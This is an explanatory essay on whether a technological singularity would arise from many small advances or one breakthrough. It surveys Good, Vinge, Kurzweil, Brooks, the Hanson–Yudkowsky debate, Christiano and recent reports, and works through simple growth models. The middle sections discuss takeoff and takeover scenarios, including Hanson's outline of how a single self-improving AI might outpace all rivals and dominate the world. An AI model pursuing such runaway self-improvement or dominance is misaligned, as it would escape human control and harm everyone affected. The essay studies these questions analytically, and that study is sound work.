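# Would a singularity come from many small advances in biology and computing, or from one breakthrough?

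## What a singularity is, and what the question asks

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives change faster than people can follow with present models. The intelligence might belong to a machine, to people enhanced by technology, or to a combination of the two. People who take the idea seriously disagree about how it would begin. Some expect it to result from many modest advances in computing, biology and related fields. Others expect a single advance to trigger it, most likely a machine that can improve its own design. The early texts mix these two views more than you would expect from how people cite them.

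### Where the idea comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a usable value, as one divided by x does when x is zero. The earliest known use of the word for technology is in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of computing, about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam's brief account describes a general acceleration, without mentioning intelligent machines or what would cause the singularity.

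The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

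Alan Turing had expressed a similar idea before Good. In 1951 he said that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, lists this remark and an earlier version of Good's argument, from 1959.

An intelligence explosion now usually means a runaway process in which intelligent machines design better machines, with each generation arriving sooner than the last. Good's few sentences give a reason to expect better machines, but they don't show that the intervals between generations shrink or that the series never peters out. Writers also disagree about where the series starts. Good starts with a machine far more intelligent than any human, while Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) start with human-level AI and use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events.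 The terms are worth keeping separate because a singularity could in principle come from enhanced humans, with no machine designing its successor.

Good's central argument describes a single breakthrough, and people usually place him on that side of the question, but he expected gradual progress to lead to it. He wrote that engineers would find the right design by "successive approximation", and that the machine would not reach the drawing board until "many people have talked big, and others have built small", conceivably with DNA. Until then, he thought, people and machines working closely together would probably do the best intellectual work, and what they could do by about 1980 would help attract large grants for the next stage.

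B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one by spending twice as much.

### Vinge's four routes

The modern meaning of the word owes most to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University. Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first printed "fling at the Singularity". The influential statement came ten years later, in a talk at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Ulam's report and observed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge superhuman intellect was the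 essence of the thing. Without it the world would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He saw four ways in which science might produce it:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- The interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that one may reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
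- Biological science finds ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Any one of these routes would be enough, and Vinge was more confident that the event would occur because there were several. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based that window largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he thought the computer, network and interface routes largely depended on that improvement. A reprint of Vinge's essay adds that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly. If so, the four routes are less independent than they appear, since a stall in hardware would slow all of them.

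He expected great speed by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because they can test a change only by living with it. Humans can imagine the results of a change before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such tests much faster still would be roughly as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals. They could also create more intelligent minds, which would do the same in turn at shrinking intervals.

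### Both accounts in one essay

Much of Vinge's essay fits the accumulation account, the view that a singularity would result from many modest advances, none decisive alone. He devoted a long section to intelligence amplification, which means raising human intellectual ability through tools, interfaces or biology. He thought this was very likely easier to achieve than pure AI, because the human brain already solves the hardest design problems. It was also happening without anyone directing it, since every improvement in finding or sharing information adds a little to natural intelligence, even though most of the developers responsible don't think of their work that way. His examples are ordinary ones, such as network access away from the desk, better decision-support software, and chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers. Of the projects he listed, he judged the Internet to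 be progressing fastest, and said it might bring on the singularity before anything else did.

In the passage on the arrival itself, Vinge instead expected a change faster than any earlier technical revolution, perhaps "in the blink of an eye", with a trigger that would probably surprise even the researchers involved. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they "were just tweaking some parameters". This sounds like the breakthrough account, in which one decisive advance would start the runaway, though the advance he describes is a very small one.

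Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge remarks that small things set off even the largest avalanche. He was making a point about human freedom to choose the starting conditions, but the image suits this question too. Suppose a skier's turn releases a loaded slope. To judge whether the skier or the winter's snow caused the avalanche, it helps to ask what would have happened if the skier had stayed at home. The snow was the main cause if the next gust of wind would have brought the slope down by evening, but the skier mattered a great deal if the slope would have held until the thaw.

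By the same test, an advance is decisive if, without it, the runaway would have come much later or not at all. The adjustment in Vinge's scene is the last one before the runaway, but it is probably not decisive, since other teams would presumably be trying similar adjustments at about the same time.

In its strongest form, the accumulation account allows for rapid change. On this account, superhuman ability has many ingredients (hardware, methods, data, instruments, ways of working together), and a single insight improves only one of them. But advances in each field make advances in the others easier, which is called convergence. As convergence proceeds, overall progress speeds up, and a dead end in one field does little to slow it because work in the others continues. Even in hindsight, nobody may be able to name the step that made the difference.

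The breakthrough account is compatible with nearly all of that history. So far, human researchers have set the pace of invention, however good their tools. On this view, only an advance that lets machines invent better than people do would remove that limit. Earlier improvements may all have been necessary, but they only gave human researchers better tools.

So the two sides can agree that small gains come first and that the end may be very fast. They disagree about whether the last ingredient differs in kind from the others or just happens to be the last.

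### Four questions that people run together

"Many small advances in biology and computing, or one breakthrough?" sounds like a single question. It contains at least four:

1. How large are the individual advances?
2. How many fields contribute?
3. How predictable are the advances?
4. How abrupt is the result?

The size of the steps, the number of fields they come from, how unexpected they are, and how sudden their effects are don't have to occur in fixed combinations. "Accumulation" suggests small steps from many fields with a smooth result, while "breakthrough" suggests one big, unexpected step from one field with sudden effects.

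The size of an advance does not determine how abruptly its effects arrive. When someone builds a pile of uranium and graphite brick by brick, each new brick changes almost nothing for a long while, because some atoms split but the chain of splittings dies out. At a certain size, each splitting causes on average slightly more than one other, and the reaction grows on its own, even though the last brick was no bigger than the rest. Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist of AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared nuclear fission to the strong form of the intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in intelligence triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. A huge advance could also take effect gradually. A laboratory might discover in one stroke how the brain learns, but need a new kind of chip factory to use the discovery, so that it reached the world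 over a decade or more.

The number of fields involved is separate from the size of the steps. Chip-making can advance for decades through small refinements within one industry, while a single large advance may need several sciences at once. One of Vinge's examples is a computer link into the optic nerve, which he thought could carry about a million bits per second. It would need a fine-scale map of the visual system and a web of very precisely placed electrodes. To add such a link to the brain's existing pathways, he suggested, researchers might need to have the electrodes present while an embryo's brain was still forming. That breakthrough would combine neuroscience, electronics and embryology.

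Individually unpredictable gains can add up to a predictable trend. Nobody in 1970 could have listed the engineering tricks that would improve computers over the next twenty years, yet their combined effect followed a curve so steady that Vinge based a forecast on it. A large advance can also be predictable. The United States announced its plan to land people on the Moon eight years before it did so.

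Writers also disagree about whether anyone can predict the world after a singularity. Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, partly on this point. The "accelerating change" school, in which he placed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds in its strong form that technology follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. The "event horizon" school, which he attributed to Vinge, holds in its strong form that nobody can foresee anything past the arrival of minds smarter than ours. The "intelligence explosion" school is Good's and Yudkowsky's own. He argued that the schools' modest claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends today's hardware trend past smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts both of the other schools. This seems right, and it limits how far trend lines can support the accumulation account, because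 a steady curve may help predict when smarter-than-human AI will arrive but is a poor guide to what happens afterward.

An abrupt result can also be predictable. If a reservoir fills at a known rate, an engineer can predict the day it will overflow. Abruptness also depends on what one measures. A chess program may improve by the same modest amount every year, but a record of only whether it beats the world champion will stay flat for decades and then jump. Researchers call a jump in a measured trend a discontinuity, and they measure its size by how many years of earlier progress it equals. A jump equal to three months of progress is barely visible, while one equal to thirty years would be hard to explain as a continuation of the earlier trend.

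### Why small gains might run away, or stall

Whether small steps end in a runaway depends first on feedback. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a technology's output speeds up its own further improvement, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement, which are software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay because each cycle requires only training a new model. Software gains include algorithmic progress, which means finding better methods that reach the same AI performance with less computation. Chip production has the longest delay because someone has to build new factories. If software gains were too weak to sustain a runaway alone, software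 and chip technology combined might still sustain one. Even an intelligence explosion could therefore come from combined advances in several industries.

Feedback by itself does not guarantee that progress will speed up. Technological feedback fades when there are diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement takes more research effort than the one before, usually because people find the easy ideas first. If one improvement takes ten researchers a year and the next takes twenty, a technology that doubles what researchers can do only keeps the pace constant. Progress speeds up only if technology makes researchers more productive faster than research gets harder, and most of the argument about growth models is about whether it does.

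The other brake is a bottleneck, a necessary step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. If a project takes ten months of thinking and two months of waiting for an experiment, a machine that thinks instantly cuts the total from twelve months to two. More intelligence won't reduce it further until someone finds a way to shorten the experiment.

Vinge himself described such a future when he imagined how the singularity might fail to happen. Hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The machines are very powerful, but none of them ever "wakes up". He thought people would probably see the period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

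Bottlenecks make it harder to tell many small advances from one breakthrough by looking only at the output. If ten slow steps hold a process back and researchers remove them one by one, the first nine removals may bring little visible gain, because some other step is still slow. Removing the tenth speeds up the whole process at once, which looks like a breakthrough.

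## The arguments for many small advances and for one breakthrough

Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines through many small steps. Some of the first are already ordinary medicine. Deaf patients receive electronic implants in the inner ear, and surgeons place electrodes in the brains of people with Parkinson's disease to reduce tremor. Nobody considers these patients a new kind of being. A later device might restore a failing memory. A better version would improve on the patient's original memory, and healthy people would start asking for it. Each step helps someone and is too small to cause much alarm, but after enough of them, most of a person's thinking could happen in their machine parts.

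Small advances can also slow and stop, but Kurzweil expects these to continue because he thinks biology and computing help each other progress. In *The Singularity*, a 2008 special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he said that studying natural intelligence gives people ideas for artificial intelligence, which then extends natural intelligence. He also said that analyzing biological systems suggests new designs for technology, which then overcomes some of biology's limits.

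However, a series of modest steps can include one that requires a breakthrough. In the same issue of IEEE Spectrum, the journalist John Horgan surveyed brain research. One of the scientists in his survey, Andrew Schwartz, had shown that monkeys can control robotic arms through brain chips, and he said that nobody had any idea how the brain encodes memories. So in 2008 the memory implant depended on a discovery that nobody had made, even though it sounds like the natural next step after the ear implant.

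Kurzweil isn't purely a gradualist, either. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he expected machines to pass human intelligence early this century and eventually to create machines more intelligent than themselves. The second prediction is close to Good's argument.

*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 report edited by Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, made a broader case for convergence. The US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce sponsored the report, which was partly a bid for research funding. Its contributors argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were growing together because they all deal with the same building blocks at the scale of a few billionths of a meter. A tool that can image or move matter at that scale is useful to a chip designer, a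 geneticist and a neuroscientist. This argument gives a good reason to expect an advance in one field to spread to the others, but not to expect runaway acceleration in that spread.

Rodney Brooks, a professor of robotics at MIT, gave the accumulation account its slogan: "The singularity will be a period, not an event." In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, Brooks (2008) argued that the usual economic and social forces would make machines gradually more intelligent, generation by generation, and that powerful AI would not spring from a sudden technological "big bang". He first used the slogan as the title of a talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit. According to a blogger's report of the event, *The Panasonic Professor* (goatchurch, 2007), Brooks talked about what the age of flight might have looked like to Parisians watching the first hot-air balloon drift over their city in 1783.

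Brooks thought that general AI would need fundamental breakthroughs, perhaps even a new conceptual framework, and that small improvements would not be enough. He listed four abilities it would require: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Getting all four might take ten years or a hundred. He therefore expected some large advances but a gradual result.

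He also thought people needn't fear being overtaken, since they would build the same technologies into their own brains and bodies and stay ahead. This is the weakest part of his case, because a company can update software on a million machines in an afternoon, while a new brain implant requires years of trials and then surgery for each patient.

### Many routes to the same result

In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) thought one of the strongest arguments for the likelihood of a singularity was the wide range of projects that might lead to it. By his count, they involved hundreds of thousands of serious researchers, many of whom didn't know they were part of the effort. Watching the projects from year to year felt to him like watching an avalanche rather than a trend.

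He still listed AI, intelligence amplification, and computer networks combined with their users, as he had in 1993, but he had replaced the direct biomedical route with "Digital Gaia", a world where networked sensors and processors in nearly every object together form something superhuman. He remarked that biological life, for all its virtues, "doesn't have legs" in this context. Two years earlier, he had listed the biomedical route alongside the other four.

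The many-routes argument can be illustrated with four independent routes, each given a hypothetical 30% chance of success. The chance that all four fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76%. If all four always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be only 30%, the same as for a single route.

Vinge's own description falls somewhere in between, since he said three of his original four routes largely depended on better computer hardware. Suppose hardware has a 50% chance of continuing to improve. If it does, each of the three routes has a 60% chance, and if it doesn't, they have none. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than if the routes were independent.

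| How the four routes are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| All independent | 76% |
| Three depend on hardware, biology is independent | 63% |
| All four depend on hardware | 49% |
| All succeed or fail together | 30% |

The 63% in the second row is an average of two cases. If the hardware keeps improving, the chance that at least one route succeeds is about 96%. If it stalls, only biology can still succeed, with a 30% chance. Under these assumptions, progress in the chip industry is a better guide to the outcome than the number of research projects.

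This argument is mainly about whether a singularity happens, not how, since any of the four routes could itself end in a single breakthrough. It does support the accumulation account in one way: if the four routes are independent, closing one lowers the chance of a singularity from 76% to 66%, so no single route is decisive. But if they all depend on hardware, a discovery that rescued the chip industry from a stall could be decisive.

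### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The best-known debate over the two accounts began on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. The economist Robin Hanson expected AI to develop roughly as farming and industry had. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thought each new technology would lead to others, as mechanical gears led to the steam engine and then the railroad. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. A long book collects their posts, along with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman and a transcript of a live debate from 2011.

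After the live debate, Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, boiled the disagreement down to one question. How large and powerful are the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking? By architecture he meant the way a mind is organized in general, as opposed to what it knows about particular subjects. He then described what would have to happen for one project to take over the world:

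1. Many powerful insights about architecture remain undiscovered, and a brain has to be restructured to use them, so ordinary humans can't.
2. Once AI research has reached a certain level, one team finds such an insight and builds an AI around it.
3. That AI finds further insights more efficiently than all the rival teams who share their results put together.
4. It rebuilds itself around each new insight until it can learn about the world faster than everyone else combined. A few weeks after starting with almost no knowledge, it knows more than the rest of the world.

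This is an opponent's summary, but it seems fair. The third step is the hard one because the AI has to beat a whole community that pools its results, not just the best human researcher. The usual advantages of software over brains, such as speed and easy copying, don't help much here because, as Hanson pointed out, every competing AI team would have them too.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to think that powerful insights remain to be found. One was that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests a general quality that could be improved. Hanson replied that the correlation could come from how people choose partners, from abilities that support one another, or from some overall feature of brain chemistry. Yudkowsky also pointed to the many known errors in human reasoning. Hanson answered that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and use of resources,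 so the errors may not be a sign of bad design. Hanson's replies offer other explanations for the evidence but don't rule out Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky used the invention of science as an example of one idea that allowed progress in many fields. Hanson thought that people had probably tried similar things many times before, but that science could not work until enough people were in contact with one another. If he is right, even an idea as powerful as the scientific method depended on many small supporting changes, none of them to the human brain.

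Hanson's case started from research on innovation in general. Most of the value, he said, comes from many small innovations, and the rare ones that are useful across many fields usually need many small ones to support them. "Intelligence" covers practically every mental task, so improving it should be an extreme case of this. He also cited Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Doug Lenat that could revise its own problem-solving rules. Yudkowsky respected its architecture more than that of any other system. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, since the more one knows, the faster one can learn. He then built CYC, a system containing a great deal of knowledge. CYC is an awkward example for Hanson because, as he admitted, it still didn't learn fast, even though it had far more content than Eurisko. He suggested that it might need more knowledge,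 or knowledge of a different kind.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded a company to model computer memory on the human brain, wrote in IEEE Spectrum that intelligence depends largely on experience and training. Even a brilliantly designed mind, in his view, would have to learn about the world before it could do much in it. He thought machines might well surpass humans without any runaway growth.

Whether insights are large is a different question from whether one project can pull ahead, though the debate tended to treat them together. A reader's comment under *Debating Yudkowsky* supposes that all insights are small, but that the first AI researcher better than any human produces ten or a hundred times as many per week as the best human. Its owners might then get a large lead.

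The size of that lead depends on the pace of progress. Say one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If both double their abilities every year, the leader is about 19% ahead. If both double every month, the leader is eight times as capable. Small steps could therefore produce a local runaway, provided they came fast enough and rivals still took as long to copy them. Hanson expected results to spread between teams, which would shorten the gap. I suspect the disagreement is mostly about how fast ideas spread compared with how fast they accumulate, and less about how big each idea is. Yudkowsky returned to the choice between local and distributed explosions in a 2013 technical report, whose last chapter calls the whole subject an open problem.

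The audience at the live debate was also closely split. It favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterward. Hanson counted this as a win, but added that contrarians usually win such debates.

### Fast change without a jump

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that the change could be both continuous and extremely fast. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins.

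Christiano's term "slow takeoff" is misleading, because people living through one would probably call it a singularity. At 3% growth a year, the economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far beyond anything in the history of the world economy, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

He expects it mainly because before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will build one that is slightly worse. That AI will already be very useful, so people will pay for it and the economy will speed up early. Similarly, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is excellent at it. A large jump would require an inexpensive change that makes an enormous difference and that a well-funded industry has overlooked.

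A slightly worse version is sometimes worth nothing, as with a key that has one wrong notch. Christiano's argument works best for things that consist of many separate tasks, each with its own threshold. Vinge, writing in IEEE Spectrum, borrowed an image from Hanson in which human-only tasks are land and automation is rising water. The land was once a continent, but by the end of the 1900s only an archipelago remained. Each island may go under quite suddenly, but the total area of land shrinks smoothly. The exception would be a task whose automation led to the automation of all the others. If AI research is such a task, automating it could matter far more than automating a thousand other jobs.

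Economic output is also an imperfect test because firms take time to adopt new tools and regulators take time to approve them. If AI abilities improved steadily but most of the economy didn't use them for years, output could stay flat and then jump. That would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, despite the steady progress in AI.

### What the analogies can tell us

People who expect one breakthrough most often point to the rise of humans. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a broadly similar structure, yet humans dominate the planet and control where chimpanzees can live. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a fairly small change in a mind's design can have enormous effects.

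Hanson thought the human advantage was culture, the ability to pass on insights and build on them. Chimpanzees have some culture, but too little to accumulate. Language made human culture more precise, and free hands let people use it. He also argued that this advantage made the population early humans could support grow faster, as farming and industry did later, but did not immediately make it larger.

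Hanson rejected the idea of a great architectural insight, but he conceded in this reply that culture has a threshold, below which it brings only minor benefits. So in his own account, gradual changes suddenly start to matter once there are enough of them. His account also includes a losing side that never caught up. He noted that latecomers to farming and industry still made big gains, while chimpanzees couldn't copy or complement humans well enough to benefit.

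Christiano objected that evolution had not selected apes for technological ability, so it could easily miss, for millions of years, a simple change that would have improved that ability enormously. AI companies are constantly looking for such improvements. I think this is the best answer to the chimpanzee argument, though engineers could still overlook an easy gain in an ability that nobody is trying to measure.

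*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, adds a reason why the human case may mislead both sides. It divides self-improvement into three kinds. The "genetic" kind changes the design of the system itself (for AI, its code and hardware). The "memetic" kind builds up reusable products of thought, such as papers, proofs and software tools. The "cooperative" kind comes from division of labor, and the report's example is that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm for a living, however good his library was. The second and third kinds drove most progress in recent human history because human genes change slowly, whereas an AI's code can change in minutes. Hanson could therefore be right that culture made humans powerful and still underestimate the role of redesign in machines.

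Vinge once thought the rise of humans was the best precedent for a singularity, but by 2010 he preferred the Cambrian explosion. About half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex animals appeared over some millions of years, and he thought the coming era might produce as much variety in decades. The comparison suits a future in which many kinds of mind develop at once, but we can't learn much about causes from it, because paleontologists still disagree about what caused the explosion. Some point to rising oxygen, some to changes in the genes that control body plans, and others to an arms race between predators and prey. Vinge also left open whether the first new minds would block the rest, which would prevent such variety.

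The third comparison, a nuclear pile reaching criticality, is useful because people understand exactly how it works. Let *k* be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. When *k* is below 1, a single fission leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) fissions before the chain dies out. That makes 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. At 1 the formula breaks down and the reaction can sustain itself. Raising *k* from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the total number of fissions by ten, even though the chain still dies out.

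Small advances that lead to a sudden change can give warning of it. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team measured the rising neutron counts as they added layers to the first nuclear reactor, and used them to predict the layer at which the chain reaction would sustain itself.

Research differs from a uranium chain reaction in that later ideas are often harder to find than earlier ones, while the last atoms to split in a short reaction are no harder to split than the first. If this is true of AI research, its *k* could rise above 1 and then fall back.

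The analogy is closer when it comes to leakage. A small pile can't sustain a reaction because too many neutrons escape through its surface. Research teams also lose ideas through publications, products and people who change jobs. In Hanson's view, no single team is big enough to go critical on its own, and the pile is the whole economy, where an idea that escapes from one firm sets off another elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks one AI could hold enough of its own improvements to be a complete pile. Both views are consistent with the physics, so the analogy doesn't show which is right.

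### Szabo's objections

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for the idea of smart contracts, rejects both versions of the singularity. He asks why it should be called a singularity at all if Brooks is right that it will be a period. He argues that every growth curve that looks exponential must eventually flatten into an S-shape, because the amount of matter within reach is finite. Even a civilization expanding in every direction can't increase its supply of matter faster than the cube of time in the long run. Szabo also sees nothing special in a future that nobody can predict, since by that standard the stock market has always been a singularity.

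Brooks is right about the word "singularity". The process he describes has no point at which a formula breaks down. Genewein and colleagues similarly say that, strictly, only hyperbolic growth leads to a singularity, because its rate rises as the quantity grows and the formula gives an infinite value after a finite time. They expect real systems to slow down far short of that. But an S-curve can flatten at a very high level. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that known physics would allow a one-kilogram computer more than 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. The best AI chips manage perhaps 10<sup>16</sup>, which leaves room for more than a hundred doublings. Nobody knows how to build anything like Lloyd's computer, and practical limits will come much earlier, but the fact that growth must end somewhere is no reason to think it will end near human intelligence.

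Szabo's better objection is about specialization. A modern economy depends on an extreme division of labor, and machines have entered it one skill at a time. Mental arithmetic was a leading sign of intelligence in 1900. Machines took over that skill, then accounting, then typesetting. Each skill had its own burst of rapid growth, but intelligence in general did not grow that way in any of these cases. Szabo thinks that even if someone built a general intelligence, specialized machines would easily beat it in the marketplace.

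The best reply is that the specialists in today's economy are general learners. A surgeon and a welder start with the same kind of brain, and years of training make them different. A machine that could learn any trade could specialize in the same way, then pass its training to as many copies as its owners wanted. This seems to be roughly how AI has developed. Genewein and colleagues write that specialization among today's AI agents is often superficial, with the same general model given different instructions. They add that groups of agents often gain more from working in parallel than from real specialization.

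Even if Szabo were right and specialized machines won every market, together they could still form a superhuman system. Genewein and colleagues treat this as one of the main ways superintelligence could arise, with specialist agents dividing up problems as people in a research institute do. If a collection of narrow machines could do everything an AI laboratory does, the feedback loop would close even though no single machine was generally intelligent. Szabo's picture of the economy therefore supports the accumulation account quite well.

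One of his points still holds. Learning programs do best where a computer can simulate the task accurately, as it can with electronic circuits, and most of the world is much harder to simulate. He therefore expected improvement to be fast in some fields and slow in others, with no runaway improvement across all of them. Genewein and colleagues similarly warn that an AI may propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but that confirming them will take as long as the experiments do.

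### A series of transformative changes

Genewein and colleagues come closer than anyone else here to combining the two accounts. They ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might lead to superintelligence. They define AGI as a system that matches the median human on most mental tasks, and superintelligence as one that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

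They describe four pathways:

- Developers keep scaling up computing power, models and data.
- Researchers find new methods, including some that break sharply with today's.
- Many AI agents organize into groups that are more capable than any member.
- AI speeds up AI research, which improves AI further.

The four routes can proceed in parallel, and progress on one may boost the others. None of them involves human biology, partly because the report starts from the point where human-level AI exists.

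One suggestion is that if progress keeps accelerating, AI may contribute to breakthroughs in many areas of science and technology, bringing a series of transformative changes rather than the single great change that people often imagine when AGI arrives. This is a possibility, not a firm forecast. It differs from the accumulation account because the individual changes in the series may be very large.

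Their estimate of recent growth multiplies three trends. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and better algorithms make the same hardware go about three times as far. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Over a decade, that would be a factor of ten billion. If spending stopped growing but the other two trends continued, the yearly factor would fall to about four and the ten-year total to about a million. Losing one of the three trends would therefore slow growth enormously but not stop it. They also attribute most of the gains in algorithms to many incremental changes.

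The group pathway is their strongest argument for accumulation. They think that large enough groups of systems would probably be superhuman at least in a quantitative sense, getting through more work than any human organization could. Even if individual systems never get much beyond human level, growing computing power would make it possible to run millions of them, perhaps within a few years. This would require no new insight into intelligence, although it isn't clear how many kinds of problem a bigger group can solve.

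They say AI-driven improvement might lead to an intelligence explosion or fizzle out quickly, and that there is no historical precedent for estimating which is more likely. Leaving an explosion aside, they think, with low confidence, that AI will probably either plateau before reaching human level or progress fairly smoothly from human level to a weak form of superintelligence.

A breakthrough could still be necessary before any of this begins. The authors report a fairly broad consensus that the basic approach behind current AI is not enough for AGI. Large research communities are working on some of the missing pieces, such as the ability to keep learning after training, and these may come from extending existing methods. The authors consider more radical changes in method nearly impossible to predict.

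One possible obstacle would require such a shift. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report, proposes that systems trained mainly on human writing may be limited to concepts that humans have already formed. The authors consider a modern model trained on the usual volume of data, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. They suggest that groups of AI systems might still get far beyond human level. I'm less sure, because copies of the pre-Newtonian model would all lack the same concepts, and adding more copies wouldn't supply them.

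## What growth models say about small gains adding up

Small gains lead to runaway growth if each gain speeds up later ones by more than diminishing returns slow them down. This is hard to judge by intuition because a slight difference in the strength of this feedback can make the difference between runaway growth and a slowdown. Economists and AI researchers therefore use equations to work out what would happen at any given strength of feedback, but they need evidence to determine how strong the feedback actually is.

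### One technology that helps improve itself

Let *A* be the level of a technology, with today's level counted as 1. For AI software, *A* could be the amount of useful work that the best programs get out of a given chip. The simplest model makes the feedback a power of *A*, and does the same for the drag from diminishing returns. If *c* is the strength of the feedback minus the drag, and *g* is today's growth rate, then

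growth rate of *A* = *g* × *A*<sup>*c*</sup>

The growth rate here is a percentage per year, like the interest on a savings account. If feedback is 0.5 and drag is 0.3, *c* is 0.2, and each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 15%.

To find *A* at a later time *t*, write the equation as d*A*/d*t* = *gA*<sup>1+*c*</sup>, move every *A* to one side and integrate. If *c* isn't zero, this gives

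*A* = (1 − *cgt*)<sup>−1/*c*</sup>

What happens next depends on the sign of *c*:

- If *c* is negative, *A* keeps rising but its growth rate falls toward zero. At −0.5, for example, *A* grows roughly with the square of time.
- If *c* is zero, the growth rate never changes and *A* grows exponentially.
- If *c* is positive, the term in brackets shrinks until it reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*cg*), and at that date *A* is infinite.

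The same thing is easier to see in doublings. After each doubling of *A* the growth rate is 2<sup>*c*</sup> times what it was, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>−*c*</sup> times as long. When *c* is 0.2, that factor is 0.87. The series 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … adds up to about 7.7, so infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 times the length of the first. Here are the results for a technology whose first doubling takes two years:

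| *c* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.15 times | 40 years | Doublings keep getting longer |
| 0 | The same | 20 years | Doublings stay at two years |
| 0.2 | 0.87 times | 11.6 years | All remaining doublings within 3.9 years |

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone working on such models believes growth would actually become infinite. People usually expect the model to stop matching reality before then. The last row of the table shows why, since the fiftieth doubling would take about 20 hours. But a model can still be useful if it fits a large part of the growth, just as an exponential describes a growing colony of bacteria until the food runs out.

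No step in the last row has to be large. If engineers only ever find improvements of 1%, a doubling takes about 70 of them, and the wait for each one is 0.2% shorter than the wait before. Nobody in the laboratory would notice that difference, but the total still reaches infinity on the same schedule. Under this equation, then, many small advances can add up to a singularity.

The equation also has a sharp threshold at zero, but the advance that crosses it may not look decisive for decades. Suppose a small discovery raises *c* from −0.01 to 0.01. In the equation, growth that would have kept slowing forever now leads to a singularity. But if the first doubling again takes two years, a millionfold improvement takes about 37 years with the discovery and 43 without it. People living through those decades would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

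Handing research over to machines, however, might change *c* by a large amount. Ord explains how recent papers get this result from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. In that model, progress depends on the amount of research labor raised to a power, λ, and on a drag, β. If a fixed number of humans does all the research, better software doesn't enlarge the workforce, so there is only drag and *c* equals −β. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so *c* equals λ − β.

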